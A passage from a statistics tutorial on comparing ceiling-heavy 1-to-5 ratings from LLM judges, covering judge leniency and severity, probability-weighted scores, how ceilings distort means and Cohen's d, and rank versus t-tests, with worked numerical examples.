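# Comparing ceiling-heavy ratings of language-model outputs: rank tests, unequal spread and effect sizes

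## Ordinal ratings, automated judges and the comparison to be made

People who build or study language models often need to know which of two systems gives better answers. Human graders are slow and expensive, so many evaluators prompt another language model, called a judge, to score the outputs. This practice is known as LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model. The judge usually returns a whole number on a short scale such as 1 to 5, and when the systems under test are good, most of the scores may well be fives. The common statistical methods make different assumptions about the scores, and on such data they can disagree about how far apart the systems are.

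*SurveyEval* (2025), a framework for grading machine-written literature surveys, describes the standard set-up, in which the prompt defines the criteria and the score range, and the judge rates each output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists variants: pointwise scoring, in which the judge rates one response on its own; pairwise comparison, in which it picks the better of two; and reference-guided scoring, in which the prompt also contains a reference answer, which helps on factual questions that the judge may not know enough to grade unaided. Scores can pile up at the top level of pointwise and reference-guided scales, but pairwise verdicts have no top level.

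*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives a reason for caution about using only pairwise verdicts to avoid the problem. Yagubyan took 29 tasks with two good responses each and ran two OpenAI models as judges, 50 times per task in each of two formats, pointwise and pairwise. The pointwise scores averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and neither judge's scores differed significantly between the responses. In the pairwise format the judges still named winners, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts on a task went against the majority verdict. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can inflate a weak or absent preference. Another possible reading is that the responses did differ in quality, but scores averaging so close to 10 left little room to show it.

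*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated judge to audit how five language models respond to people in a mental health crisis. For each response, the judge's prompt contained the user's message, the type of crisis, the response itself and the matching row of a protocol that psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience had helped to write. The judge returned an integer from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate) and a brief justification. The five models produced 30,660 responses, more than a panel of clinicians would have read, and the judge scored each one three times, giving 91,980 ratings.

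### Ordinal ratings and ceilings

An ordinal rating is a score whose levels are ordered but not necessarily equally spaced. On the crisis scale, a 4 is better than a 3 and a 2 is better than a 1, but those two steps need not be the same size, and a clinician might well care most about the step away from "harmful". Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that the levels 1 to 5 could be replaced with the letters A to E, or with the numbers 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, without changing the information in the ratings. A conclusion that changes under such a relabelling depends on the choice of numerals as well as on the order of the ratings.

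Raters often use five levels rather than ten out of habit, but *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark about when language models should disregard what they remember of a user, tested the choice in a small trial. It compared rubrics of 5 to 10 points on 30 samples with three judge models, which agreed with each other most often on the 5-point version. This is some support for a short scale, though 30 samples are few and exact agreement is easier with fewer levels. For a third task, where the only outcomes of interest were failure, partial success and success, *PersistBench* used three levels. The fewer levels a scale has, the more often two outputs get the same rating, which statisticians call a tie.

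A single rating on a short ordered scale is a Likert-style item. A Likert scale proper is a set of related items whose ratings the researcher adds up or averages, as the psychologist Rensis Likert recommended. The judge in *ChatTogoVar* (Mitsuhashi, Fujiwara and Yamaguchi, 2026) produced such a sum by rating each answer from 0 to 10 on accuracy, completeness, logical consistency, clarity and evidence, for a total between 0 and 50. This total has up to 51 possible whole-number values, compared with five for a 1-to-5 item, so ties are rarer. An answer reaches the maximum only with full marks on all five items.

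Methodologists have long disagreed about whether a sum of ordinal items can be treated as an ordinary measurement with meaningful distances. Some hold that sums behave well enough in practice, while others reply that adding numbers without fixed distances cannot create distances. Syiem and Velloso find much less disagreement about single items, for which most researchers who have written on the question advise against methods that assume equal steps. Judge ratings on a 1 to 5 scale are usually single items, so this advice applies to them directly, although many evaluators average them anyway.

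A ceiling effect occurs when so many outputs get the top rating that the ratings can't show differences in quality among them. One model assumes that each output has a continuous latent quality, which the judge converts to a rating using cut points. Every output above the highest cut point gets a 5, however far above it is. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale.

*Evaluating large language models as tools for public health education on scoliosis* shows a clear ceiling effect. On a scale with a maximum of 6, Claude Opus 4.6 received the top score in 65.6% of its ratings, ChatGPT in 21.7% and DeepSeek in 18.9%. Claude clearly led the other two, but the ratings cannot show how much better its best answers were than its merely excellent ones, because about two thirds of its ratings are the same number. Ceilings are a common problem, particularly with automated judges,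 which tend to score generously. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), even the responses that lost a preference comparison scored only slightly below the winners.

### One question with three answers

Such comparisons often use six statistical terms. The mean is the sum of the ratings divided by their number. The median is the middle rating when the ratings are sorted, or the midpoint of the middle two if their number is even. The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around their mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance from it. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis under test, usually that the systems do not differ, were true. The false-positive rate is the share of comparisons between equal systems in which a test reports a difference, and evaluators usually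 aim to keep it at 5%. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists.

An evaluator usually wants to know whether system A tends to score higher than system B. There are at least three ways to measure this: the mean of A minus the mean of B, the median of A minus the median of B, and the probability of superiority. The probability of superiority is the chance that a random score from A beats a random score from B, with ties counting as half a win. It is written p, is unrelated to the p-value, and equals 0.5 when neither system has the advantage.

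The mean, the median and the probability of superiority can lead to three different conclusions about the same ratings. In a made-up example, system X scores 1, 4, 4, 5 and 5, while system Y scores 4 every time. Y has the higher mean, 4.0 to 3.8, and both medians are 4. But a random output of X beats Y two times in five, ties two times in five and loses once in five, so X's probability of superiority is 0.6, counting ties as half. If the five levels are relabelled as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, the medians remain equal and the probability of superiority is still 0.6. However, X now has the higher mean, 23 to 16, even though no output got better or worse.

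The mean can still be a reasonable choice. X produced one terrible answer, and an evaluator of crisis responses may care about that answer more than about the other four together. The probability of superiority counts it as one loss, no worse than a loss by a single level. The mean gives it extra weight, and how much depends on the numerals assigned to the levels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, prefers means to medians for a related reason, namely that medians hide what happens in the tails of a distribution. The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and it is better to make it before looking at the results.

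People often confuse which question a test answers. The Mann-Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, is the standard test for comparing two independent groups using the ranks of their pooled scores. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), which used it on quiz results, says that the test "compares the medians", then describes it as testing whether scores in one quiz tend to be higher. The second description is better, because two groups with the same median can still give a small p-value. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) adds that a small p-value suggests that one group tends to have higher values, but an effect size is needed to show by how much.

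The choice of test also depends on how the evaluator collected the ratings. In an independent design, each system answers its own set of prompts, so the outputs of A and B have no natural pairing. In a paired design, both systems answer the same prompts, so the analysis can compare their ratings prompt by prompt.

Both designs can occur within one study. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) had three language models rate conference submissions. It used the Mann-Whitney test to compare the ratings of accepted and rejected papers, which are separate groups. It used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the usual rank-based test for paired scores, to compare the reviewers with one another, because all of them had rated the same papers.

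Tests on judge ratings are now common. In the genetics study above, GPT-4o judged three systems' answers to 1,500 questions about human gene variants. Mitsuhashi and colleagues analyzed the ratings with a Friedman test, a rank-based test for three or more systems on the same questions, and then compared pairs of systems with signed-rank tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), on software that retrieves legal documents, also settled on the signed-rank test to compare two systems over 117 queries. Arawjo cites eleven published papers as examples of tests run directly on judge scores, and considers the practice dangerous because a biased judge can produce a significant difference where human raters find none. Many evaluators run no statistical tests at all. Arawjo also cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any.

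Researchers who do run tests don't agree on a method either. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from the 2024 meeting of CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, where the ratings mostly come from people filling in questionnaires. Among 309 pairwise comparisons of ordinal data, they counted 84 t-tests, which compare means, 61 signed-rank tests and 34 rank-sum tests. Researchers were about as likely to compare means as ranks for much the same kind of data.

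### The example

Arawjo notes that independent designs are uncommon in AI evaluation because most benchmarks put the same questions to every system. They are still the simplest place to start, since the Mann-Whitney test and its closest alternatives assume independent groups. Suppose that systems A and B each answer a different set of 100 prompts from a common pool, and that a judge rates every output once on a scale of 1 to 5. The counts below are invented.

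| Rating | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| System B | 55 | 25 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 100 |

Both systems have a median rating of 5 because more than half of each system's ratings are fives. An evaluator who reported only medians would have to call them equal, even though one received 80 fives and the other 55.

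## Why judge scores pile up at the top of the scale

In the example, 80 of system A's 100 ratings are fives, but we can't tell why from the count alone. The answers may deserve fives under the rubric because its standards are too low. The judge may be lenient and give fives to answers that trained people would rate lower. Or the judge may use only a few of the five levels, so every answer above some rough standard gets the same rating. Each cause needs a different fix, and several can be present at once.

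To tell these causes apart, an evaluator needs independent information about the quality of some outputs, such as human ratings or planted errors. If the outputs are good and the rubric is easy, people who apply the rubric also give mostly fives, and the judge lowers its rating when someone inserts a serious error. A lenient judge rates outputs higher than people do and still gives high ratings to those with planted errors. The evaluator can spot a judge that uses few levels more easily, by giving it outputs that range from terrible to excellent and counting the distinct ratings. If the judge uses only two or three, the scale is in practice much shorter than it looks, whether or not those ratings are at the top.

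Leniency does little harm to a comparison when scores are well below the top of the scale. If a judge adds half a point to every output, both systems gain equally and the difference between them stays the same. Near the top, the best outputs can't gain the full half point, so the stronger system gains less and the difference shrinks.

### Measurements of the pile-up

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* measured how often judges fail to separate two responses. It used 12 judge models, three of them trained for judging, and 5,000 prompts, each with two responses, one of which GPT-4 preferred. Each judge rated every response separately, ten times, with sampling that let the rating vary between runs. Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the preferred response got the higher score. Lenient agreement also counts ties as correct, so the gap between the two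 is the share of ties. On the 1 to 5 scale, Meta's Llama 70B had 50.1% strict and 92.6% lenient agreement, so 42.5% of the pairs were ties. For InternLM2.5 20B, 69% were ties.

These figures alone don't show why the scores are so high. Both responses to a prompt may have been good, and GPT-4's choice between them may have rested on a slight difference. The paper's explanation is that most responses look strong when a judge sees them in isolation. The ratings were also unstable. For the most consistent judges, 70 to 80% of the ratings matched the judge's most frequent rating of the same response, and for the least consistent, only 40 to 50% did. When most scores lie in a narrow band, a random change of one point can change which response scores higher.

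Some judges score most outputs near the top of the scale even when many of them are wrong. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected research-level mathematics problems, each with one solution by an expert and nine by language models. They checked the model solutions by hand and kept four correct and five wrong ones per problem. Four judge models then rated the solutions from 1 to 10 using the same prompt, which reserved a 10 for completely correct and rigorous solutions. The two GPT-OSS judges, open-weight models from OpenAI, used the whole scale. The two Qwen judges, from Alibaba, gave scores clustered near 10, especially the larger one, although half of the solutions were wrong. The problems, solutions and prompt were the same for all four, so the difference must come from the judges.

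Despite the ceiling, the larger Qwen judge separated correct from wrong solutions about as well as the two GPT-OSS judges. Son and colleagues computed the probability of superiority of correct over wrong solutions, which was 69.5% for the Qwen judge and 69.0% and 71.4% for the GPT-OSS judges. One likely reason is that they ran each judge 64 times per solution, and averages of 64 ratings can differ where single ratings would tie. An evaluator who calls the judge once per output doesn't have this advantage.

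In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executive of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. With ordinary labels from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", about 60% of the executives got the middle rating. Another prompt told the model to give a 1 to the worst 20% of the group, a 2 to the next 20%, and so on. The model gave a 1 to 0.2% of them and a 2 to 3.4%. The executives' quality can't explain this, because a fifth of any group is in its bottom fifth. The result shows that a judge can underuse the bottom of a scale even when instructed to use it, though this is not strictly a ceiling effect, since many ratings were threes and fours.

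The same model did better when it had more information. Rilke and Sliwka also had it rate job applications that they had generated at set quality levels, and it came close to the requested distribution when it saw five applications at once. When it rated workers from noisy but objective performance data, its ratings showed no leniency and were more accurate than those of human raters. The prompt about executives gave little more than a name, a company and a year. Leniency may therefore be partly a default when the input gives a judge little reason to score lower.

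A language-model judge can use very few of the scores available to it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three human examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 Thai bar-exam essay answers from 0 to 10, in half points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every answer either 3.5 or 7.5, while the examiners' scores ranged from 0 to 9. On a larger set of 150 answers, it used only two other scores, and those rarely. Its average on that set was 5.03, so it was coarse but not lenient. If every answer had been good enough for a 7.5, the scores would have piled up there as they do at a ceiling, even though 7.5 is well below the top of the scale.

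Given the same instructions, GPT-5.4 Mini was instead the most lenient judge, with the highest average score on the 150 answers (6.39). Three of the answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. GPT-5.4 Mini gave them 7.5 or 8, while three larger models gave them between 5.5 and 7. In its written justifications, it noted that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete, but it still placed the answers in the category for good reasoning. Reading a sample of justifications is worthwhile because the scores alone would not have shown that the judge was ignoring half of the rubric.

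### Judges that score low or avoid both ends

LLM judges do not always score generously. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam on the exam's scale of 0 to 1000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human reference, while the other eleven judges scored 23 to 189 points below it. The reference is not very solid, since the human scores came from online correction services that did not identify the raters.

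The results for 1,400 English essays are firmer, because two trained raters had scored each essay. Eleven of the twelve judges scored these essays, and all eleven scored below the raters on all four sets, by 1% to 42% of the score range. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1%. Correlations with the human scores would not have revealed the problem. On the Brazilian essays, these correlations were similar for all twelve judges (0.47 to 0.56), although the harshest and the most lenient were 219 points apart.

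Severity also changed between versions of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than the older Nova Lite. Updating the judge could therefore create or remove a ceiling even if the systems under test stay the same.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found low scores on a wider range of material. They tested three recent language-model judges and two "decision models", which return probabilities over the permitted ratings and write no text. The three language models and one decision model, Jev, rated outputs lower on average than people did on six of seven sets of ordinal ratings, which covered dialogue, assistant replies and essays. The gap was widest for essays by learners of English, where 36.3% of the human labels were at levels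 4 and 5, compared with at most 4.2% of the ratings from any of these four judges.

Rounding explains part of that gap. Nearly half of the human labels for these essays were averages halfway between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up. They suspect that the human raters also followed conventions the rubric did not mention, though they call this explanation exploratory. An automated judge need not be harsh on these essays. In one of its answer formats, the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, matched the labels about as often as the human raters matched one another.

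Other judges underuse both ends of the scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, used a test for cognitive impairment in which patients draw a clock and clinicians score the drawing from 0 to 5. They assembled 597 drawings, about 100 at each level. GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 best drawings and a 4 to 60 of them. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that should have received a 0.

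Some error towards the middle is unavoidable, because a wrong rating can only be too low for a perfect drawing and too high for the worst. An image model trained on such drawings faces the same limits, so it is a fairer comparison. GPT-5 erred towards the middle in 34.0% of its ratings, against 25.6% for the trained model, so the excess is real but smaller than the raw counts suggest. GPT-5 also gave a 5 to 26 drawings whose correct score was 4, and to 22 of the best drawings. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of a scoring habit, since GPT-5 evidently could use the top level. It could also mean that GPT-5 could not tell a 4 from a 5 in these drawings.

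Sunkavalli found a similar compression of scores in the Brazilian essays, where the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Chance errors in the human scores inflate this pattern, because an essay that reached the top fifth partly by luck will tend to score lower with any other rater. To check for this in the English essays, Sunkavalli sorted them by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The compression remained in two of the four sets, was absent in one and reversed in another.

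A ceiling therefore depends on the judge, the rubric and the outputs together. Llama 3.3 70B was lenient on the Brazilian essays, but on the English ones it scored below the trained raters by 4 to 28% of the range. Even a harsh judge will produce a ceiling if nearly all the outputs deserve the top rating, which is more likely with a strong model's answers to routine questions than with learners' essays. To find out whether a judge has a ceiling, an evaluator has to try it on a sample of the actual outputs and count the ratings at each level.

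### Changes to make before running a test

If the sample shows a pile-up, the anchors (the descriptions or examples that define each level) are the simplest thing to change. A more demanding description of a 5 should turn some fives into fours. Rilke and Sliwka got poor results when they used percentages as anchors. The ratings spread out more, but the average rose from 3.41 to 3.57 because the model mostly used the top two levels more often.

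Scored examples worked better in the clock study. Zhang and colleagues added 30 to the prompt, five for each level, and the share of top-level drawings that GPT-5 rated correctly rose from 22% to 52%. At the bottom level it rose only from 35% to 41%. The average error fell from 0.67 to 0.56 levels. However, someone has to score the examples, and including them makes every call to the judge longer.

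A stricter prompt adds almost nothing to the cost of each call, but there is little evidence that it keeps scores from piling up. The mathematics prompt already included a warning that partial arguments were insufficient, and the Qwen judges' scores still clustered near 10. Son and colleagues tried two other prompts, one with a scale of 0 to 7 and one that asked only whether the solution was correct. The solutions stayed in almost the same order, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.96, but they tested only the GPT-OSS judges, whose scores had shown no ceiling effect. An evaluator who changes the prompt also has to rescore all earlier outputs, because the old and new ratings aren't comparable.

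Evaluators can also correct a judge's severity with a sample of human scores, but this doesn't remove a ceiling. When Sunkavalli subtracted each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, the typical error fell from 191 to 160 points. With only ten essays, it fell to 167. The gain is worthwhile for anyone who needs the scores themselves, for instance to decide who passes. But subtracting half a point from 80 ratings of 5 leaves 80 tied ratings of 4.5.

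Longer scales reduce ties. The table compares results on five-level and ten-level scales for four of the judges in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. "Correct" means that the preferred response scored higher, and "reversed" means that it scored lower. The last column counts ties as half correct.

| Judge | Scale | Correct (%) | Tied (%) | Reversed (%) | Correct plus half of ties (%) |
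|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 | 71.4 |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 | 74.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1–5 | 29.4 | 62.2 | 8.4 | 60.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1–10 | 42.7 | 39.7 | 17.6 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7 | 51.8 | 12.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9 | 44.2 | 16.9 | 61.0 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 | 51.4 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 51.2 |

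Llama 70B put most of the newly separated pairs in the right order. InternLM2.5 20B halved its ties but ordered the separated pairs wrongly as often as correctly, so the extra levels added only noise. Five of the twelve judges gained more reversed pairs than correct ones. Having fewer ties is therefore a poor sign of success unless the evaluator also checks some of the new orderings against human preferences.

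Longer scales can also reduce agreement with people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six judge models and 12 graduate students rate 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which falls when one rater scores consistently higher than another, even if both rank the items alike. Agreement between models and people was highest on 0 to 5 and lowest on 0 to 10, though the best scale varied between benchmarks. The study is weak evidence about ties because raters could use fractions on every scale, so the scales differed more in range than in number of levels.

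Pairwise comparison avoids the ceiling but, as Yagubyan's results suggested, can exaggerate weak preferences. Comparing many systems also takes many more judge calls, since ten systems form 45 pairs. The order in which the judge sees the responses can influence the verdict, and verdicts can form a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. A verdict also doesn't show whether either response is good. In the running example, A and B answered different prompts, so the judge could not compare their answers to the same prompt.

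Rating several outputs in one prompt is a compromise that keeps the rating scale. For Rilke and Sliwka's executives, it widened the spread, but rating in groups of five raised the share of ratings at the lowest level to only 0.8%, and the average rating went up again. Joint rating also makes each score depend on the other outputs in the prompt, while most tests assume that observations are independent.

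### Probability-weighted scores

Before a language model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, the unit of text in which it writes. An ordinary rating keeps only the number that the model ends up writing. A probability-weighted score averages over all the levels instead. If P(k) is the probability of the rating k, the score on a scale of 1 to 5 is

S = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

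where the five probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that for one response the judge gives a probability of 0.90 to a 5 and 0.10 to a 4. For another it gives 0.55 to a 5, 0.35 to a 4 and 0.10 to a 3. The most probable rating is 5 in both cases, so a judge that always writes its most probable rating would produce a tie. The weighted scores are 4.90 and 4.45. Applied to system A, the method could turn 80 identical fives into 80 different numbers.

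*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compared these weighted scores with ordinary ratings from 1 to 10 on ten sets of response pairs, breaking ties between ordinary ratings at random. Averaged over the sets, weighted scores from Selene-1, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 favored the preferred response in 80 to 82% of pairs, while ordinary ratings did so in 74 to 78%. The weighted scores correlated no better than ordinary ratings with human and GPT-4 scores of single responses, so the gain was mainly in telling responses apart.

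Weighted scores failed for two other judges. With Qwen3 14B, they lowered accuracy from 74% to 64%. Prometheus, a model trained to be a judge, did not follow the required prompt and produced no usable scores. Evaluators should therefore test weighted scores on their chosen judge before relying on them. A small classifier trained on Qwen3 14B's internal activations reached 78% accuracy, but this approach requires training data and access to those activations.

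Even where they work, weighted scores require access to the token probabilities, which some providers do not offer. The judge must also give its rating before writing any reasoning. The weighted score is a mean, so it again relies on the assumption of equal steps between levels. A response with even odds of a 3 or a 5 scores 4.0, just below one with a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5, which scores 4.1. With the numerals 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 from the previous section, the scores are 24 and 18.5, which reverses the order. A rank test on weighted scores therefore depends on how the evaluator numbered the levels.

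## What a ceiling does to means, standard deviations and Cohen's d

Evaluators usually start with the means and standard deviations of their ratings, and often add Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. A ceiling shrinks both the difference between good systems' means and the standard deviation, so d can come out too small or too large.

### Quality, cut points and the mean rating

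We can calculate these effects with the latent model, in which cut points turn an output's quality into a rating. Suppose the quality of a system's outputs follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. A scale of 1 to 5 has four cut points. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) explain in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* that the probability of a rating is the area under the normal curve between the cut points on either side of it.

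The share of outputs above a cut point c is Φ((m − c)/s), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Every output gets at least a 1, plus one point for each cut point it exceeds, so with cut points c₁ to c₄

mean rating = 1 + Φ((m − c₁)/s) + Φ((m − c₂)/s) + Φ((m − c₃)/s) + Φ((m − c₄)/s)

The calculations below use cut points at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. These cut points round quality to the nearest whole number, with everything below 1 counted as a 1 and everything above 5 as a 5. Quality has no upper limit, so a system can have a latent mean of 6. The table shows what happens as a system's latent mean rises while its latent spread stays at 1.

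| Latent mean | Ratings of 5 (%) | Mean rating | Standard deviation of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 31 | 3.93 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 69 | 4.62 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 93 | 4.93 | 0.29 |

Each system is one unit better than the one above it, but the mean rating rises by only 0.93, then 0.69, then 0.31. The standard deviation of the ratings falls too, although the quality of the outputs varies as much as before. Because d is the difference in means divided by this smaller standard deviation, it shrinks less than the difference itself. It is 0.96 for the first step, 0.88 for the second and 0.63 for the third, whereas d for the underlying quality is always 1.

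*The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on whether personalized AI counterfactuals make distant policy risks feel closer, found this kind of pattern in human answers. In its second study, the treatment raised the share of participants at the top of the scale by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points on all seven attitude items. The paper estimated the effect with ordinary least squares, which compares means, and with a Tobit model, which treats an answer at either end of the scale as a limit on the person's true position. The Tobit estimates were larger, as the latent model predicts. However, the Tobit model assumes normally distributed attitudes and equal steps between the levels, so the result can't confirm those assumptions.

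### Why the spread depends on the mean

A mean rating close to 5 leaves little room for variation. For any rating x between 1 and 5, the product (5 − x)(x − 1) is zero or more. Multiplied out, it is 6x − 5 − x². Averaging this over all the ratings shows that the average of x² is at most 6 × mean − 5. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, equals the average of x² minus the square of the mean, and therefore

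variance ≤ (5 − mean)(mean − 1)

The variance reaches this limit only when every rating is a 1 or a 5. At a mean of 3, the limit is 2 × 2 = 4, so the standard deviation can be as large as 2. At system A's mean of 4.74, the limit is 0.26 × 3.74 = 0.97, so the standard deviation can't exceed about 0.99. System B's ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.02, which is larger than any set of 100 ratings with A's mean could have.

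Whole-number ratings also set a lower limit on the standard deviation. The least variable ratings with a mean of 4.74 are 74 fives and 26 fours, which have a standard deviation of 0.44. For B's mean of 4.25, the standard deviation can range from 0.43 to 1.56. The same two means can therefore give a d from just under 0.4 to about 1.1, depending on how the ratings below 5 are distributed.

Near a ceiling, the better system will usually have the smaller standard deviation, so equal standard deviations are a less reasonable first guess than on many other scales. This matters for any method that assumes the two groups have equal standard deviations, such as Student's t-test, the older form of the t-test.

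### Three values of d for one pair of systems

In the running example, the means are 4.74 and 4.25, so A leads by 0.49 points. The standard deviations are about 0.58 for A and 1.02 for B. With equal group sizes, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances:

√((0.58² + 1.02²) / 2) ≈ 0.83

Dividing 0.49 by 0.83 gives a d of about 0.59. But some researchers divide by the standard deviation of one group, usually the control group, to express the effect relative to the spread before the change. If B is the system already in use, this gives 0.49 / 1.02 = 0.48. If A is in use and the evaluator wants to know how much worse B is, the divisor is 0.58, and the same 0.49-point gap gives a d of 0.85.

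The pooled value also depends on how many outputs each system contributed, because the larger group has more weight in the pooled variance. With the means and standard deviations unchanged, d would be 0.69 if A had answered 300 prompts and B 100, and 0.53 if those numbers were reversed. Evaluators who report d should therefore say which standard deviation they used, and readers should be careful when comparing values of d from studies with different group sizes.

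When nearly all ratings are at the top of the scale, a small difference in means can produce a large d because the standard deviation it is divided by is close to 0. Suppose A receives only fives, while B receives 90% fives and 10% fours. The means are 5.0 and 4.9. A's standard deviation is 0 and B's is 0.3, which gives a pooled value of 0.21 and a d of about 0.47. In the running example, a difference in means almost five times as large gave a d of 0.59. If B receives 20% fours instead of 10%, d rises to 0.71. If the evaluator divides by A's standard deviation instead of the pooled value, d is undefined because the divisor is 0.

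A d of 0.47 is arithmetically correct here but easy to misread. It suggests a difference that users would notice, when the only change is that one output in ten got a 4 instead of a 5. Reporting the difference in points and the number of ratings at each level takes one more line and prevents this misunderstanding.

### Equal quality with different ratings

In the examples so far, the ceiling has distorted the size of a difference. When two systems also differ in how much their quality varies, the ceiling can create a difference or reverse one. The next table shows three systems with the same cut points as before. The first is consistent and the other two are erratic.

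| System | Latent mean | Spread | 5 (%) | 4 (%) | 3 (%) | 2 (%) | 1 (%) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 4.6 | 0.5 | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.57 |
| Erratic | 4.6 | 1.5 | 53 | 24 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 4.19 |
| Erratic, improved | 4.9 | 1.5 | 61 | 22 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 4.36 |

The consistent system and the erratic one have the same average quality, but the erratic system's mean rating is almost 0.4 points lower. Its terrible outputs get ones and twos, which pull the mean down, while its superb outputs get the same 5 as an output that just passes the highest cut point. With 100 ratings per system, a t-test would be significant in about nine comparisons out of ten.

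The improved version has a higher latent mean than the consistent system and more fives, but its mean rating is still 0.2 points lower. Its latent mean would have to rise to about 5.3 for the two mean ratings to be equal. A comparison of means would then show no difference, although the erratic system's latent mean would be 0.7 units higher. Ranking the ratings reduces this problem here but doesn't remove it.

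The erratic system's ratings look much like those of system B in the running example, which received 55 fives, 25 fours, 12 threes, 6 twos and 2 ones. Despite the similarity, A's ratings suggest that its lead does not come from unequal spread. With a latent mean of 4.6, A could reach 80% fives only if its spread were about 0.12. Outputs that consistent would almost never get a 3, but A received four threes and a two.

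Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, brought these problems to psychologists' attention. They searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert". Every article that analyzed ordinal data used a metric model, a method such as the t-test that treats the levels as equally spaced measurements. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching notes on such data, gives the number of articles as 68.

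A figure in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* plots the mean rating against the latent mean and spread, and marks three kinds of error. In a false alarm, the latent means are equal but the mean ratings differ, as with the consistent and erratic systems above. In a miss, the latent means differ but the mean ratings are equal. In an inversion, the group with the higher latent mean has the lower mean rating. The paper also gives a less artificial example, the star ratings of two films, for which a t-test and an ordered probit model (a regression that estimates the latent means) find differences in opposite directions.

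According to Liddell and Kruschke, averaging several items does not fix the problem. In the latent model, averaging five items with the same ceiling reduces random noise, but if all five understate the quality of outstanding outputs, so does their average. They also warn that an analyst who treats the ratings as numbers cannot reliably detect the problem. Standard deviations are misleading near a ceiling, because B's larger standard deviation could mean that its quality varies more or only that its mean is lower.

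These demonstrations show that the errors can occur, and the survey shows that psychologists used methods vulnerable to them, but neither shows how many published conclusions are wrong. False alarms and inversions of this kind require unequal spread, because with equal spreads and shared cut points a higher latent mean always produces a higher mean rating. Unequal spread is plausible enough to take seriously for language models, since one system may give dependable but ordinary answers while another is excellent on most prompts and fails badly on a few.

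### A different number for the same level

The numbers assigned to the levels can also decide the result of a t-test, even without a ceiling or any assumption about latent quality. Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test*, describes a hypothetical trial of a depression therapy with 10,000 people in each group. The outcome has four levels: no improvement, slight improvement, substantial improvement and symptom-free. The shares of people at these levels are 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% in the control group, and 15%, 35%, 35% and 15% in the treatment group.

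With the levels numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, both groups have a mean of 2.5. Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different standard deviations, gives a p-value above .999, so the therapy appears to do nothing. Karch then numbers "no improvement" as 0 instead of 1 and keeps the other numbers the same. The means become 2.35 for the treatment group and 2.30 for the control group, and the p-value becomes .005, so the therapy now appears to work even though no patient's outcome has changed.

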